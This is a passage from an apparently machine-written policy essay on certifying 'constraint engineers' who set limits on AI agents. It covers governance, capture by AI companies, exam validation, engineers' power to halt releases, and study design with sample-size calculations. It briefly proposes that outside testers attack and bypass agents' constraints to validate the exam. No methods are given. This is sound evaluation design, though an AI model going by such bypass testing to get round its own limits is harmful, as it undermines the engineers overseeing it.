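ACM would be a good alternative, particularly for research on whether professionalisation works. But it opposed licensing software engineers, so some members might resist even a modest scheme. ISACA could sell an examination soonest and already knows many of the employers, but its examinations are mostly multiple choice, so it would have to add practical engineering tests.

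The UK engineering bodies would be more useful later, when there are constraint engineers to register. The Engineering Council licenses institutions, including BCS, to assess candidates for its titles. A specialist group could join one of these institutions and avoid years of applying for its own charter. Britain already has three chartered bodies in cybersecurity, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Establishing Chartership in the cyber security industry*, and another overlapping body would confuse employers.

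Whichever host the engineers choose, the people who write the standard should be separate from the people who sell the examination. Otherwise, the people writing the standard would lose sales by making the examination harder.

### When a few companies employ the experts

Constraint engineers work in many industries, but those who know most about the newest agents work for a few AI companies. These companies also hold the records of the most serious incidents and could supply many of the examiners. A new association would need their help and might accept their conditions to get it.

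AI companies could control a professional association without employing a majority of its members. Suppose three companies employ 150 of an association's 1,000 members. If the companies encourage their staff to vote and 90% do, the staff cast 135 votes. If only 15% of the other 850 members vote, they cast about 128. The companies' candidates would win with the support of about one member in seven.

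The privacy profession has a similar problem, but it has more employers. IAPP (2026) announced a chair from Workday, a vice-chair from General Motors and a new director who leads OpenAI's privacy lawyers. Directors from several industries are less likely to want the same rule than directors from three AI companies. The IAPP also earns its money from many customers, so losing one employer's business wouldn't ruin it.

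An association for constraint engineers could allow each employer only one board seat and limit any company's contribution to, say, 5% of the association's income. It should reserve seats for engineers at small organisations and for lay members. Elections alone may not be enough. Members can elect up to four of the UK Cyber Security Council's 12 trustees, but its report for 2025 lists six trustees in post, only one of them from the membership.

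### Adoption and the examination

The easiest measure of success is how many employers ask for the certificate, but it can mislead because a government can increase registrations by paying the fees. Renewals after the subsidy ends are better evidence, as are job advertisements that require the certificate and lower insurance premiums when a certified engineer set the limits. The association should report these as shares of the workforce, which it would first have to estimate for constraint engineers.

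Employers can adopt an examination even if it is bad, so somebody has to check whether scores reflect the quality of an engineer's work. In the pilot, independent testers could spend a day attacking the agents that each candidate maintains, without knowing the candidate's score. The association would then compare the results of the attacks with the examination scores.

A correlation of 0.3 between them, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, would be modest but useful. The pilot would need about 85 engineers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

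The association should do this before employers start using the scores to hire. If they hired only the top half of candidates, the correlation among the people hired would fall to about 0.19, because the weakest engineers would be missing. The study would then need more than 220 engineers, and a smaller study might make a good examination look useless.

### Whether engineers can stop a launch

The association also needs to know whether a certified engineer's refusal has any effect. It could ask employers how often certified engineers withheld approval, how often a director overrode them and how long the agent kept running after each objection. It should publish the totals without naming the engineers.

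If a company reports that its engineers have never refused to approve a release, its agents may be excellent, or its engineers may be afraid to refuse. To find out which, an outsider could plant a fault in a test release, with a director's permission, and see whether the engineer notices it and whether the release stops. If the engineer reports the fault but the release continues, she doesn't have the authority described in her job description.

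The association could also compare the pay and promotion of engineers who refused approval with those of colleagues who didn't. Retaliation through pay was still possible at Boeing after the law changed. A pattern over several years would be much stronger evidence of retaliation than a single case.

### Counting harm

The most important measure is whether certified engineers' agents do less harm. It requires far more data than the other measures because serious incidents are rare.

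Suppose 10 in every 1,000 deployments have a serious incident each year, and certification would halve that to 5. A study should have an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power), and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none (5% significance). The number of deployments needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.005 × 0.995) / (0.010 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

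In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The study would need about 9,400 deployments in total, with about 47 incidents expected in one group and 23 or 24 in the other.

| Yearly incidents per 1,000 deployments | Deployments needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 10 to 5 | About 4,700 |
| From 10 to 8 | About 35,000 |
| From 1 to 0.5 | About 47,000 |

The formula assumes that deployments fail independently. If one engineer oversees 20 agents and misunderstands a payment tool, several of those agents may fail together. Even a correlation of 0.05 between deployments under the same engineer would nearly double the required sample, from 4,700 to about 9,100 deployments in each group.

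A small association could never collect that much data. An insurer or a large software vendor might, if it counted incidents the same way for everyone. The count should come from payment records or claims rather than engineers' own reports, because a certified engineer may be more willing to admit a mistake and would then look worse than a colleague who hid one.

Outside tests can give an earlier answer. If testers could bypass the constraints on 30% of agents run by uncertified engineers and 20% of those run by certified ones, testing about 290 agents in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The testers would have to keep changing their methods, or engineers would learn to pass the test. A difference that large would justify continuing the scheme, though it wouldn't show how much harm the engineers had prevented.

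### If the better companies certify first

Even a very large study can mislead if careful companies are the first to choose certification, just as conscientious doctors may be more likely to seek a certificate.

Suppose careful companies have 5 incidents a year per 1,000 deployments and careless ones have 15, and that certification makes no difference to either. If 80% of certified deployments belong to careful companies but only 20% of uncertified ones do, the rates will be:

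Certified: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 per 1,000

Uncertified: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 13 per 1,000

Certified teams would have 46% fewer incidents, and a certifying body could truthfully advertise this, even though its certificate had no effect. Including more deployments in the study would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Researchers could compare companies of the same size in the same industry, but company records rarely show how careful a manager is.

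Comparing each company with its own past removes some of this problem, but models improve every few months, so incidents might have fallen even without the certificate.

A staggered introduction deals with both. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployments at 400 companies. It divides the companies into four groups by lottery and requires certified engineers in one more group every six months. Until the last group joins, the insurer can compare companies that have the requirement with companies still waiting for it. The lottery makes the groups similar on average, including in ways nobody has measured.

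If the yearly rate fell from 10 incidents per 1,000 deployments to 6 in the first group and from 10 to 8 among the waiting companies, the best estimate would be that the certificate prevented two incidents per 1,000 deployments. It would not be four, because the rate also fell by two among companies still waiting for the certificate. With 2,500 deployments in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the insurer should analyse all the groups over the full two years and might still need data from other insurers.

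The lottery is essential because, without it, careful companies would volunteer to go first and the insurer would again be comparing good companies with bad ones. The waiting companies might also train their engineers early, which would make the certificate look less effective than it was.

Some companies' customers would wait up to 18 months longer than others for the protection of a certified engineer. This delay is easier to defend when assessors are scarce, as they were at the UK Cyber Security Council, because most companies would have to wait anyway. For an agent that could do serious harm, the insurer should require an outside test from every company at the start and stagger only the certificate requirement.

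Neither of the two recent professions provides this kind of evidence. The GDPR took effect across the EU on the same day. CHECK had different deadlines for team leaders and team members, but each deadline applied to every company at once, which left no companies for comparison. A government that buys agents could get better evidence by drawing lots to decide which departments must use certified engineers first.
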